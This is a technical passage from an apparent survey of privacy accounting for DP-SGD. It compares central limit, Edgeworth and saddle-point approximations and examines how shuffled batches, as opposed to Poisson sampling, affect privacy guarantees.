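For T = 10,000 steps and a grid spacing of 10⁻⁴, Kulynych and colleagues evaluated the curve in about 500 milliseconds on a six-core desktop computer. The grid method took roughly 100 to 700 times as long.

Most of the speedup comes from composing only once. The grid method averages about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per query, so the direct algorithm produces a whole curve in about the time of one query. Once the lists exist, each further α takes only a lookup and a little arithmetic. With access to the composed list, one could also compute δ at every grid point in one pass and take the envelope of the lines, which would give the same curve at a similar speed.

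The choice of method can also greatly affect running time outside machine learning. Gomez and colleagues recomputed the trade-off curve of TopDown, the algorithm that added noise to the 2020 US census counts. They report that earlier custom code took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors, while theirs took a few seconds on a laptop.

Any method that accurately computes the tails of X and Y can supply the curve, so Fourier transforms aren't required here either. For example, *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the same census problem and computes the two error rates from tail probabilities of sums of discrete Gaussian noise.

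Standard accounting software does not perform this last calculation. The accountants in Google's dp_accounting library return ε and δ, although the library's privacy loss distributions contain everything needed for the curve. The Python package riskcal takes such a distribution and returns β for any chosen α, using the algorithm described here. By default, its DP-SGD accountant, which works with the training library Opacus, uses connect-the-dots discretisation with a spacing of 0.0001. Another package, gdpnum, returns a table of β values, a fitted μ, and a measure of how well the Gaussian curve matches the computed one.

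## Central limit and Edgeworth approximations

The total privacy loss of a run is a sum of thousands of small terms, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of each term. A normally distributed loss corresponds to a Gaussian trade-off curve, so G_μ with the right μ should be close to the curve of a long run. A formula gives μ without a grid or a Fourier transform. However, the approximation comes with no error estimate, and for some realistic runs it is badly wrong at small δ.

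### Why the curve approaches G_μ

The likelihood ratio of one training step at output x is 1 + qw, where

w = e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)) − 1.

If x comes from P, then w has mean zero and variance v = e^(1/σ²) − 1. When qw is small, the step's privacy loss log(1 + qw) is close to qw − q²w²/2, which has mean −q²v/2 and variance about q²v. If x comes from Q, large values of w are slightly more likely, which raises the mean to +q²v/2 and hardly changes the variance.

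Now add up T steps and write μ² = Tq²v. By the central limit theorem, the total loss is approximately N(−μ²/2, μ²) without the record and N(μ²/2, μ²) with it. These are exactly the privacy losses for telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), because the log-likelihood ratio of those two distributions at z is μz − μ²/2. The run's trade-off curve therefore approaches G_μ with

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Bu and colleagues derived this limit for Poisson sampling. It rests on a general theorem by Dong and colleagues about increasingly long sequences of steps with symmetric trade-off curves. Suppose that the sum of the steps' Kullback–Leibler divergences converges to K, the sum of the second moments of their losses converges to s², and both the largest single divergence and the sum of the third absolute moments go to zero. Then the composed curve converges to G_μ with μ = 2K/s, uniformly in α. In all their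 examples s² = 2K, so μ = s, and they leave open whether that equality always holds. It does under their conditions, because the density of Y is e^y times the density of X, and two normal distributions with means ±K and variance s² can satisfy this only if s² = 2K.

For the CIFAR-10 run, the formula gives μ ≈ 1.56, close to the 1.57 from numerical accounting.

### What the limit assumes

Bu and colleagues assume that σ is fixed and that q√T approaches a positive constant as T grows, so the sampling rate q must shrink like 1/√T. If q stayed fixed, μ would grow without limit and no privacy would remain. Dong and colleagues point out that q√T is usually small in deep learning. For the image classifier AlexNet, trained with batches of 128 on about 1.2 million images for about 90 passes, q√T is roughly 0.1.

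A single run has only one q and one T, so it can't satisfy or violate an assumption about a limit. The practical conditions are that qw is small at nearly every step and that many steps contribute comparable amounts to the total loss. The CIFAR-10 run meets both conditions despite its high sampling rate, because the heavy noise gives w a standard deviation of only 0.11.

The formula can also overstate or understate privacy. Without sampling (q = 1), the exact value is μ = √T/σ, and for σ = 1 the formula gives a value 31% too high. That error would be harmless, since it understates privacy. Overstating privacy is more worrying, and the formula does this at the small values of δ that people report.

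### Where it understates the privacy loss

Bu and colleagues presented the limit as a stronger guarantee than the moments accountant. They trained a network on MNIST's 60,000 training images for 45 passes, with batches of about 256 and σ = 0.7. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gave ε = 7.10 and the limit gave 5.07. To improve accuracy, they proposed reducing the noise until the limit's ε rose to the value the moments accountant had given. This is safe only if the whole difference arises because the moments accountant overstates ε. If part of it is error in the limit, the model gets less noise than its stated guarantee requires.

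The central limit approximation can greatly underestimate ε, as it did in the test by Gopi and colleagues with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷.

With these settings and T = 1,000, the central limit formula gives μ ≈ 0.061, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.27 at δ = 10⁻⁷. This ε is too small. An attacker can declare the record present if any single step has a privacy loss above ε. When such losses are very rare, this attack shows that the run's δ is at least about T times the δ of one step at the same ε. Combined with the formula for the one-step profile, this bound implies that the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁷ is at least 0.68, more than two and a half times the central limit value.

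The record enters only one batch on average in this run (qT = 1). A very large total loss usually comes from a single step in which the record took part and the noise hid it poorly. The normal approximation describes totals built from many comparable contributions, so it gives far too little probability to losses this large.

Bu and colleagues checked the approximation numerically in their own experiments and found it very accurate. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Uniform convergence means that the largest vertical gap between the two curves goes to zero, but a gap of 0.001, which would be invisible in a plot of the trade-off curve, is 10,000 times larger than δ = 10⁻⁷.

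These objections don't apply to Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) itself, because its definition is exact. Gomez and colleagues report that μ-GDP is commonly mistaken for a purely asymptotic guarantee. A μ fitted from below to a numerically computed trade-off curve gives a valid guarantee. Only the μ from the limit formula is approximate.

### A bound that holds for finite runs

The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the distribution of a standardised sum can be from the normal distribution for a given number of terms. Dong and colleagues use it to obtain a valid bound for finite T. For one step, let k be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, s₁ the standard deviation of the privacy loss and m₃ its third absolute central moment. With

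μ̃ = 2√T k/s₁ and γ = 0.56 m₃/(√T s₁³),

the run satisfies f-DP for

f(α) = max{G_μ̃(α + γ) − γ, 0}.

This is the Gaussian curve moved left and down by γ. The three one-step quantities are integrals that a computer can evaluate quickly. The bound applies to steps with symmetric curves, so each step has to be symmetrised before composition, which already loses some accuracy.

For the CIFAR-10 run, μ̃ is about 1.60 and γ is about 0.021. The bound limits the attacker's true positive rate to 69% at a false positive rate of 10%, compared with the actual 61%. The bound is much looser at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of zero, it allows a true positive rate of 35%, although the correct value is zero. The bound therefore cannot certify any δ below 0.35, however large ε is.

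Increasing the number of steps T reduces γ very slowly. The ratio m₃/s₁³ is never below 1, so γ is always at least 0.56/√T, and reaching 10⁻⁵ would take more than three billion steps. Dong and colleagues say the 1/√T rate is not sharp enough for tight guarantees unless T is large.

"Gaussian Differential Privacy" proves a better rate, 1/n, for the gap between the composed trade-off curve and G_μ when each of n steps satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) with ε = μ/√n. In its simulations, the gap appears to be about 0.1/n for μ = 1, and with ten steps the two curves differ by less than 0.013. Steps with Gaussian noise don't satisfy pure differential privacy, so this result doesn't cover DP-SGD.

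### Correcting for skewness

The central limit theorem uses only the mean and variance of the loss. An Edgeworth expansion adds corrections for the shape of its distribution, using higher cumulants. The cumulants of a random variable are the coefficients κ_r in the expansion

log E[e^(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …

The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. All the others are zero for a normal distribution, so the third and fourth measure departures from normality. Cumulants of independent variables add, so each cumulant of the run's total loss is T times that of one step.

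Subtract the mean of the total loss and divide by its standard deviation. The third cumulant then becomes the skewness λ₃ = κ₃/κ₂^(3/2), which shrinks like 1/√T, and the fourth becomes λ₄ = κ₄/κ₂², which shrinks like 1/T. Exponentiating the series gives

E[e^(tS)] ≈ e^(t²/2) (1 + λ₃t³/6 + λ₄t⁴/24 + λ₃²t⁶/72),

where S is the standardised loss and terms that shrink faster than 1/T are left out. Each power of t corresponds to a known polynomial times the normal density φ. Converting term by term and integrating gives the distribution function

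F(h) ≈ Φ(h) − φ(h) [λ₃(h² − 1)/6 + λ₄(h³ − 3h)/24 + λ₃²(h⁵ − 10h³ + 15h)/72].

The central limit theorem is the first term alone.

Zheng and colleagues apply this expansion twice, once to the loss without the record and once to the loss with it. Let F_X and F_Y be the distribution functions of the two standardised losses. To find f(α), they solve F_X(h) = 1 − α for the threshold h and then compute

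f(α) = F_Y((h − m) s_X/s_Y),

where s_X and s_Y are the standard deviations of the two total losses and m is the difference between their means divided by s_X. Earlier central limit results assumed symmetric curves, for which s_X and s_Y are equal. Keeping them separate makes the method suitable for the asymmetric curves of DP-SGD.

For identical steps with light-tailed losses and a symmetric curve, the error of this approximation shrinks like T^(−3/2), compared with T^(−1/2) for the central limit theorem. The result covers only values of α away from 0 and 1.

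### How well the correction works

Zheng and colleagues tested the Edgeworth approximation with σ = 1 and q = 0.5/T^(1/4), for up to 500 steps. Here q shrinks too slowly for the central limit theorem to apply. The central limit curve was still far from the exact curve at 500 steps, while the Edgeworth curve matched it almost perfectly at every number of steps tested. The Edgeworth curve was also more accurate when q was proportional to 1/√T, where the theorem does apply.

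For 500 steps, the exact computation took 14,212 seconds on a laptop, or almost four hours. The Edgeworth approximation took 0.30 seconds and the central limit formula took 0.0003 seconds. However, the exact method was a slow recursion used only as a reference, and Fourier accountants have since removed most of the approximations' speed advantage. The Edgeworth approximation still has the advantage that its running time doesn't grow with T when all steps are identical.

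The size of the skewness gives a rough idea of when to trust either approximation. For small q, the skewness of the total loss is close to

(e^(1/σ²) + 2) √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) / √T,

so more noise and more steps both make the loss more nearly normal. This agrees with what Gomez and colleagues observed when they fitted Gaussian curves to exact ones: the fit always improved with more steps or more noise, although it depended on the sampling rate in a less regular way.

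For the two runs discussed above, the cumulants calculated directly for the dataset without the record give a skewness of about 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 run and about 0.38 for the run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and T = 1,000. Four standard deviations above the mean, the correction changes the normal tail probability by about 5% for the CIFAR-10 run. For the other run, the term in λ₃ is about four times the normal tail probability, and the remaining two terms together are about eight times that probability.

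When successive corrections grow like this, there is no reason to trust the approximation, wherever the series is cut off. The problem arises because the polynomials in h become large in the tail while the normal density becomes tiny. In extreme cases, the approximate distribution function can decrease or leave the range from 0 to 1. Saddle-point methods avoid this by centring the approximation on the relevant part of the tail.

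### The Edgeworth Accountant

An Edgeworth approximation becomes a guarantee only with a bound on its error. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Edgeworth Accountant*, provide one for the privacy profile. Let F_X and F_Y now stand for the distribution functions of the total losses themselves, without standardising. The profile is

δ(ε) = 1 − F_Y(ε) − e^ε (1 − F_X(ε)).

Their estimate replaces both functions with Edgeworth expansions and, unlike the method of Zheng and colleagues, doesn't require solving for a threshold. For DP-SGD, they compute it separately for adding and removing a record and take the larger δ.

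If the expansions are within Δ_X and Δ_Y of the true functions, the true δ(ε) lies within

Δ_Y + e^ε Δ_X

of the estimate. This gives an upper and a lower bound. Wang and colleagues take the Δs from an explicit error bound for the first-order expansion, which uses λ₃ but not λ₄. The bound requires only the first four moments of each step's loss. Its leading term is

0.1995 K/√T,

where K is the standardised third absolute moment of the loss plus its standardised first absolute moment. For identical steps, they show that the error bound can be improved to order 1/T.

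The same Δs also give a bound on the trade-off curve. At any threshold, the false positive rate is off by at most Δ_X and the false negative rate by at most Δ_Y, so f(α) is at least f̂(α + Δ_X) − Δ_Y, where f̂ is the approximate curve. For the CIFAR-10 run, the general version of the error bound gives Δs of about 0.011, ignoring a smaller remainder. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Valid guarantee? | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
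|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical accounting (μ = 1.57) | Yes | 61% | 6.4% |
| Central limit formula (μ = 1.56) | No | 61% | 6.3% |
| Berry–Esseen bound | Yes | 69% | 36% |
| Edgeworth, general error bound | Yes | 65% | 26% |

The guarantee is even looser for the privacy profile, because of the factor e^ε. At ε = 3, the true δ is about 0.06, and the interval from the general bound extends more than 0.2 in each direction. The 1/T version is tighter, but an error of exactly 1/T would still be 0.0005 for this run, 50 times the conventional δ of 10⁻⁵. To limit the error at large ε, Wang and colleagues also prove that the upper tail of the loss without the record falls off fast enough to outweigh e^ε. Far out in the tail, the true and approximate probabilities are both tiny, so their difference is too.

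Their experiments reflect these limits, plotting the guaranteed interval only for δ = 0.1, which is much too large for a published guarantee. The estimate without an interval does well in harder conditions. With q = 0.05, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a second-order version was closer to the Fourier accountant's bounds than either the central limit theorem or Rényi accounting. They also report success in the setting where Gopi and colleagues had found the central limit theorem inaccurate, but they use q = 0.01 and δ = 0.015 instead of q = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and the larger δ makes the test much easier.

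Wang and colleagues consider the guaranteed interval most useful for very long compositions. The time needed to compute it does not depend on the number of steps T if the steps are identical, and is proportional to T if they all differ. In a test that combined two kinds of steps with different sampling rates, Gopi and colleagues' software returned negative values of ε for very large numbers of steps, while the Edgeworth interval remained stable.

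For ordinary training runs, an engineer comparing many combinations of batch size, noise and training length can screen them quickly with the Edgeworth estimate, then run a Fourier accountant on the chosen combination to get the privacy guarantee.

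## The saddle-point approximation

Central limit and Edgeworth approximations are most accurate near the mean of the total privacy loss, but a small δ depends on the upper tail. The saddle-point accountant recentres the distribution on the part of the tail that determines δ and makes its approximation there. Statisticians have long estimated tail probabilities this way. *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy* (Alghamdi, Asoodeh et al., 2022) brought the method to privacy accounting, and *The Saddle-Point Method in Differential Privacy* (Alghamdi, Gomez et al., 2023) revised and extended it.

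The accountant comes in two versions. Steepest descent gives a very short formula with no proven error bound. The tilted Gaussian version takes slightly more work, but it has an error bound, so it can support a privacy guarantee.

### The profile as a contour integral

Let Y be the total privacy loss of a run when the record is present. Its cumulant generating function is K(t) = log E[e^(tY)]. For T identical steps with Poisson sampling,

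K(t) = T log E[(1 − q + q e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)))^(t+1)], with x drawn from N(0, σ²).

The power is t + 1 because averaging over P instead of Q adds one factor of the likelihood ratio. K(t)/t is the Rényi divergence of order t + 1, so a Rényi accountant uses the same function.

The profile is the average of (1 − e^(ε−Y))₊. This function has a kink at Y = ε, which makes it awkward to approximate. An inverse Laplace transform writes it as a combination of smooth exponentials:

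(1 − e^(−x))₊ = (1/2πi) ∫ e^(zx)/(z(z + 1)) dz.

The integral runs up a vertical line in the complex plane, through any point t > 0 on the real axis. Setting x = Y − ε and averaging over Y turns e^(zY) into e^(K(z)), which gives

δ(ε) = (1/2πi) ∫ e^(F(z)) dz, with F(z) = K(z) − εz − log z − log(1 + z).

This formula is exact, and by Cauchy's theorem the integral has the same value for every t > 0. The choice of t still matters in practice, because on a badly placed line, large positive and negative parts of the integral nearly cancel.

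### Expanding around the saddle

On the positive real axis F is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum t₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives

K′(t₀) = ε + 1/t₀ + 1/(t₀ + 1).

Along the vertical line through t₀, the size of e^F is largest at t₀. The point is thus a minimum in one direction and a maximum in the other, like the middle of a saddle. Most of the integral comes from its neighbourhood, where

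F(t₀ + is) ≈ F(t₀) − F₂s²/2.

Here F₂ is the second derivative of F at t₀, which equals K″(t₀) + 1/t₀² + 1/(1 + t₀)². What remains is the integral of a Gaussian function of s, and the steepest-descent estimate is

δ(ε) ≈ e^(F(t₀)) / √(2πF₂).

Alghamdi and colleagues also give a more accurate estimate, which multiplies this one by

1 + F₄/(8F₂²) − 5F₃²/(24F₂³),

where F₃ and F₄ are the third and fourth derivatives at t₀.

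To find δ at a given ε, a program computes K and its derivatives by numerical integration, solves one equation for the saddle point t₀, and substitutes t₀ into the approximation. A good starting value for the search is (b + √(b² + 4))/(2s), where s is the standard deviation of Y and b is the number of standard deviations by which ε exceeds the mean of Y. For the CIFAR-10 run at ε = 7.45, this formula gives 2.67, and the saddle point is at about 2.78.

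The time this takes does not depend on T, because for identical steps K is just T times the function for one step. If the run uses several noise levels or sampling rates, the program adds up one such function for each kind of step.

Calculating F₂ from the expression above is safer than copying the expanded formulas in the papers, which contain errors. Both papers print t₀(t₀ + 1)K″ instead of t₀²(t₀ + 1)²K″, although the introduction of the 2022 paper has the correct term. The 2023 paper also gives the derivatives of the two logarithms the wrong sign. The 2022 pseudocode for the tilted Gaussian version contains two erroneous divisions, one by α and one by β.

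### A worked example

Take Gaussian noise with μ = 1 and ε = 1. The total loss Y is then N(1/2, 1), so K(t) = t/2 + t²/2, and the saddle-point equation becomes

t + 1/2 = 1 + 1/t + 1/(t + 1).

Its solution is t₀ ≈ 1.542. At this point F ≈ −0.948 and F₂ ≈ 1.575, so the estimate is 0.3875/3.146 ≈ 0.123. The exact value is 0.127, so the estimate is 3% too low. (The misprinted formula would have given 0.170.)

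With F₃ ≈ −0.667 and F₄ ≈ 1.205, the correction factor is about 1.037. It raises the estimate to 0.1277, which is 0.6% too high. But adding terms does not always help. The 2023 paper groups the terms of the series differently, and its second-order and third-order estimates, 0.131 and 0.122, are no real improvement on the leading term.

The estimate gets better further out. At ε = 4.4, where δ is about 10⁻⁵, the leading term alone is only 0.2% too low.

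### Exponential tilting

The contour integral has an equivalent in ordinary probability, which uses a tilted distribution. Tilting the distribution of Y by t means multiplying its density at each y by e^(ty) and rescaling it to integrate to 1, which makes large losses more likely. The tilted loss Ỹ has mean K′(t) and variance K″(t). Tilting a sum of independent losses is the same as tilting each loss, so Ỹ is still a sum of T independent terms.

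Undoing the tilt inside the average gives another exact formula for the profile:

δ(ε) = e^(K(t) − εt) E[w(Ỹ − ε)], where w(x) = e^(−tx)(1 − e^(−x))₊.

In the example at ε = 4.4, the original loss exceeds ε with a probability of about 0.00005, and even a small absolute error in that probability would be large relative to δ. At the saddle point, the tilted loss has mean 4.82 and exceeds ε with a probability of 66%, so ε is near the center of the distribution, where a normal approximation is most accurate. δ is now small mostly because of the factor e^(K(t) − εt), which the accountant computes directly from K. An error in the remaining average is therefore multiplied by a small number.

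The extra terms in the saddle-point equation also come from w. Scaled to integrate to 1, w is a probability density with mean 1/t + 1/(t + 1). At the saddle point, the mean of Ỹ exceeds ε by the mean of this density. The density's variance, 1/t² + 1/(t + 1)², is the sum of the other two terms in F₂.

The tilted Gaussian version replaces Ỹ with a normal variable that has the same mean and variance. The average then has a closed form. With

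γ = (K′(t) − ε)/√K″(t), α = t√K″(t) − γ and β = (t + 1)√K″(t) − γ,

which are not error rates here, the estimate is

δ(ε) ≈ e^(K(t) − εt − γ²/2) (r(α) − r(β)),

where r(z) = (1 − Φ(z)) e^(z²/2).

In the worked example, γ ≈ 1.042, α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, and the formula gives the exact value, 0.1269. The formula is exact for Gaussian noise at any ε and t because a tilted normal variable is still normal. Steepest descent is not exact for Gaussian noise. Its error in the example comes from the logarithms in F, so it does not depend on the number of steps. As the number of steps in a run grows with the overall μ fixed, the steepest-descent error approaches its nonzero value for Gaussian noise.

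### The moments accountant from the same formula

The moments accountant can be derived from the same exact formula. The function w never exceeds 1, so replacing its average with 1 gives

δ(ε) ≤ e^(K(t) − εt) for every t > 0.

Abadi and colleagues' accountant uses the t that minimizes this bound, the solution of K′(t) = ε. It discards everything else about the distribution of Ỹ, including the two logarithms in F and the square root. A later refinement replaces 1 with the maximum of w, t^t/(1 + t)^(1+t).

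For Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the formulas give:

| Method | δ at ε = 1 | δ at ε = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original moments accountant | 0.88 | 0.00050 |
| Refined moments accountant | 0.25 | 0.000041 |
| Steepest descent, leading term | 0.123 | 0.00000905 |
| Steepest descent with correction | 0.128 | 0.00000907 |
| Tilted Gaussian (exact in this case) | 0.127 | 0.00000907 |

Both moments bounds are safe but much too high. The saddle-point estimates are far closer to the true values and take almost no extra computation, but a user can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is too high or too low.

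### A proven error bound

For the tilted Gaussian version, Alghamdi and colleagues bound the error with the Berry–Esseen theorem, applied after tilting. The function w rises to one peak and then falls, so the values of Ỹ for which it exceeds a given level form an interval. The theorem limits the error in the probability of that interval. Adding up the levels from zero to the peak shows that the estimate is within

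e^(K(t) − εt) · t^t/(1 + t)^(1+t) · 1.12 m_t/K″(t)^(3/2)

of the true δ(ε). Here m_t is the sum, over all steps, of the third absolute central moments of the tilted one-step losses.

The product of the first two factors is the refined moments bound at t, so the error is at most that bound times a factor that shrinks like 1/√T for nearly normal losses. The result holds for any t > 0. The saddle point is a natural choice, but an accountant may use whichever t gives the lowest total.

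For the CIFAR-10 run, the last factor is about 0.04. At ε = 7.45, where δ is 10⁻⁵, the error bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Adding it raises the ε guaranteed at δ = 10⁻⁵ only from 7.45 to about 7.51. Without tilting, the theorem's error bound for this run is about 0.02, 2,000 times as large as δ.

Tilting reduces the error bound by a larger factor when δ is smaller. Alghamdi and colleagues derive a limit as the number of steps T grows, with ε kept b standard deviations above the mean loss. At b = 6.4, which corresponds to δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, the error bound with tilting is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times the one without. The limit describes repeating a fixed step, so the total privacy loss grows indefinitely. It assumes that the averages over steps of the mean, variance and third moment converge, and that b grows more slowly than T^(1/6). The bound for finite T requires neither assumption.

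The finite bound requires E[e^(tY)] to be finite for every t > 0. DP-SGD meets this condition because the loss grows only linearly with the output, while the Gaussian density falls off much faster. The contour integral also requires a technical condition on the density of Y, which Gaussian noise satisfies. If a mechanism has an infinite loss with probability p, K is infinite. The accountant then applies the method to the finite losses, multiplies the result by 1 − p and adds p.

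K must also describe the training procedure actually used. Sarwate and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the saddle-point accountant, warn that small changes to an algorithm can alter its formal guarantee.

For DP-SGD, Alghamdi and colleagues compose only the removal direction, which is safe only if Lebeda and colleagues' conjecture about Gaussian noise holds. Repeating the calculation for addition avoids relying on the conjecture. It uses

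K(t) = T log E[(1 − q + q e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)))^(−t)],

again with x drawn from N(0, σ²). The loss in this direction can't exceed −T log(1 − q), so δ is zero from that ε onwards.

### Tests on DP-SGD

Alghamdi and colleagues checked the accuracy of their estimates against the exact contour integral, which they evaluated numerically to 50 digits. They also compared the estimates with the refined moments accountant, the central limit formula and the PRV accountant, which they ran with permitted errors of 0.1 in ε and 10⁻¹⁰ in δ.

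With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 2,000, the three saddle-point estimates of the privacy profile were indistinguishable when plotted. At most values of ε, the relative error in δ was orders of magnitude smaller for the corrected steepest-descent estimate than for the other accountants. Part of the gap to the PRV accountant is due to the chosen settings, since a finer grid would have made that accountant more accurate.

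They also varied the number of steps from 10 to 2,000, with q = 0.01, σ = 0.65 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Once qT exceeded 1, so that a record had joined more than one batch on average, the error in ε was below 1%. The corrected estimate's error was below 0.1% at qT = 3 and below 0.01% at qT = 16. Errors larger than 1% occurred only in very short runs, where a large loss tends to come from a single step. Tilting makes such a step more likely but doesn't spread the loss over many steps.

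The 2023 experiments used much smaller values of δ. With q = 0.01, σ = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁵, the steepest-descent estimates of ε were accurate to within 0.1% for runs of 1,500 to 4,500 steps. The moments accountant overestimated ε, and the central limit formula underestimated it. Rounding errors prevent existing Fourier accountants from reaching δ this small. At 3,000 steps with the same q and σ, the proven upper and lower bounds were also close together.

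Alghamdi and colleagues then used the settings of the CIFAR-10 run, with 100, 250, 500 and 2,000 steps. The steepest-descent estimate was accurate at all four step counts. The proven bounds were loose at 100 steps and tightened as the number of steps grew. In general, the estimates appear to be several orders of magnitude more accurate than the proven bounds guarantee. Alghamdi and colleagues leave better bounds as an open problem.

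The saddle-point accountant's speed advantage is smaller in practice than the theory suggests. Its running time doesn't grow with T, whereas that of Gopi and colleagues' PRV accountant does, but all the accountants in the 2023 comparison ran in seconds on a laptop. Only the reference calculation took long, using 48 hours of processor time. The saddle-point accountant also has to solve a new equation for each ε, while a Fourier accountant computes the whole profile from one composition.

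### Building the trade-off curve

The error bound makes it possible to build a valid trade-off curve out of saddle-point values:

1. Choose a list of values ε ≥ 0.
2. At each ε, compute the tilted Gaussian estimate for removing a record and add its error bound. Do the same for adding a record, and let δ⁺ be the larger of the two totals.
3. Draw the line 1 − δ⁺ − e^ε α and its mirror image, e^(−ε)(1 − δ⁺ − α).
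4. At each α, take the highest line, or zero if all the lines are negative.

The result is a valid lower bound on the true trade-off curve because δ⁺ is at least the true δ(ε). Using more ε values can't remove the slack caused by the error bound.

For the CIFAR-10 run, treating the total loss as Gaussian with μ = 1.57 gives these limits on an attacker's true positive rate:

| Method | Valid guarantee? | At 10% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
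|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical accounting | Yes | 61% | 6.4% |
| Edgeworth, general error bound | Yes | 65% | 26% |
| Tilted Gaussian with error bound | Yes | 64% | 6.7% |
| Steepest descent, leading term | No | 59% | 6.4% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the proven bound is hardly better than the Edgeworth one. The lines that determine this part of the curve have a large δ, so tilting helps little. At a rate of 0.1%, the bound is almost as good as numerical accounting.

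The last row shows the danger of using an estimate without its error bound. The figure at a 10% false positive rate depends on the profile near ε = 0.78, where the true δ is 0.395 and steepest descent gives 0.373. The resulting line is too high, so the curve implies that no attack can exceed a 59% true positive rate when 61% is possible. Alghamdi and colleagues tested the accuracy of ε only at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵, where steepest descent is far more accurate than it is here. Their results are therefore little evidence of its accuracy in the middle of the trade-off curve.

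Differentiating the estimate is no safer, because the formulas that turn δ(ε) and δ′(ε) into a point on the curve need the exact profile. An approximation can be close to δ and still have a noticeably different slope, so a bound on the error in δ does not limit the error in δ′. In the worked example, differentiating the leading term at ε = 1 gives the point (0.064, 0.704). The true curve is at 0.700 for that false positive rate, so the estimate slightly overstates the mechanism's privacy.

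## Batches that are not drawn by Poisson sampling

Every curve so far assumes Poisson sampling, but few training programs use it. Batches of varying size are awkward for the hardware, and picking random records out of a dataset too large for memory is slow. Most programs shuffle the data, cut it into equal batches and go through them in order. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 while computing privacy as if for Poisson sampling. Shuffling often protects a record less well than Poisson sampling does, and the calculation then overstates the privacy.

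### Shuffled batches

In one pass over shuffled data, a record takes part in exactly one of T steps. The steps are therefore not independent, since a record in the first batch can't also be in the second. The other records can also reveal which batch it is in, because with batches of b records, that batch contains only b − 1 others, while each of the remaining batches contains b.

Chua and colleagues give an example that uses zero-out adjacency, which replaces a record with a ghost record whose gradient is always zero. This keeps the number of records the same, as fixed batch sizes require. For Poisson sampling, the guarantee is the same as for adding or removing a record. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) compares shuffling with Poisson sampling, also under zero-out adjacency.

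Suppose that, in units of the clipping bound C, the record's gradient is +1 and all the others are −1. A batch without the record's place sums to −b. The batch with its place sums to −b + 2 if the record is real and −b + 1 if it is a ghost. After adding b to every sum, the attacker has T noisy numbers. One of them, at a random position, is centred on 1 under P and on 2 under Q, and the rest are centred on 0. With little noise, the attacker can find the record's place even when the record is absent, so the random order gives no protection.

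Their test declares the record present if the largest number exceeds a threshold c. Its error rates are

α = 1 − Φ((c − 1)/σ) Φ(c/σ)^(T−1) and β = Φ((c − 2)/σ) Φ(c/σ)^(T−1).

For σ = 0.5, T = 10,000 and c = 2.14, the false positive rate is 10% and the true positive rate is 44%. With Poisson sampling at q = 1/10,000, no test can exceed about 12%. (A test's true positive rate exceeds α by at most √(α(1 − α)) times the standard deviation of Q/P under P, which is about 0.073 here.)

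The gap is just as large in terms of ε. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and with the same settings, Chua and colleagues find that ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.994 for shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling barely improves on it. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. But at very large ε, Poisson sampling has the higher δ because it can draw the same record many times, so neither method is better over the whole curve.

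*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the lower bounds on ε to several passes and again finds substantial gaps. It also shows how to do Poisson sampling at scale with massively parallel computation, which removes the mismatch.

Nobody has an exact accountant for shuffling, and the pair in the example is only conjectured to be the worst case. Shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so we can safely bound one pass as 1/σ-GDP and E passes as √E/σ-GDP. De and colleagues shuffled the images in their CIFAR-10 run, using three full batches per pass for about 667 passes. With σ = 9.4, the bound is μ ≈ 2.75, which limits an attacker to a true positive rate of about 93% at 10% false positives. The real limit may be much lower, but the 61% computed for Poisson sampling is not a proven limit for their shuffled run.

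### Too little noise for one pass

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) derives a noise level below which one shuffled pass can't be private. It lets the attacker subtract every gradient except the target example's. Dividing by σ then leaves T draws from N(0, 1) under P. Under Q, one draw at a random position comes from N(1/σ, 1) instead.

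They too use a test on the largest value. It gives the closed-form curve

f_max(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − α)^(1/T)) − 1/σ) · (1 − α)^((T−1)/T).

Since this is the curve of one particular test, the true trade-off curve lies on or below it. Now set the threshold at 1/σ. A present record exceeds it at least half the time. The largest of T noise values rarely exceeds √(2 ln T), so if 1/σ is above that level, false positives are rare. The result is that whenever σ is below 1/√(2 ln T), the attack advantage is at least about

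½ (1 − 1/√(4π ln T)).

(Ertan and van Dijk state this as a distance between the curve and the line 1 − α, which equals the advantage divided by √2.) For T = 10,000, any σ below 0.233 leaves an advantage of at least 0.45. This threshold on σ falls slowly as T grows and is still about 0.17 at 23 million steps. The same threshold applies to Poisson sampling with q = 1/T, but the guaranteed advantage is multiplied by about 0.63, the probability that the record is included in at least one batch.

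They also argue that this much noise already ruins accuracy. With batches of 128 and σ = 0.29, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten passes, although ε was at least 103.7. The drop seems to come mostly from the small batches and from training settings tuned without noise. De and colleagues reached twice that accuracy with far more noise, because their batches were 128 times as large, which left about a quarter as much noise per record in the batch. The theorem itself rules out only runs with very little noise and places no limit on a run with σ = 1.

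### Random allocation

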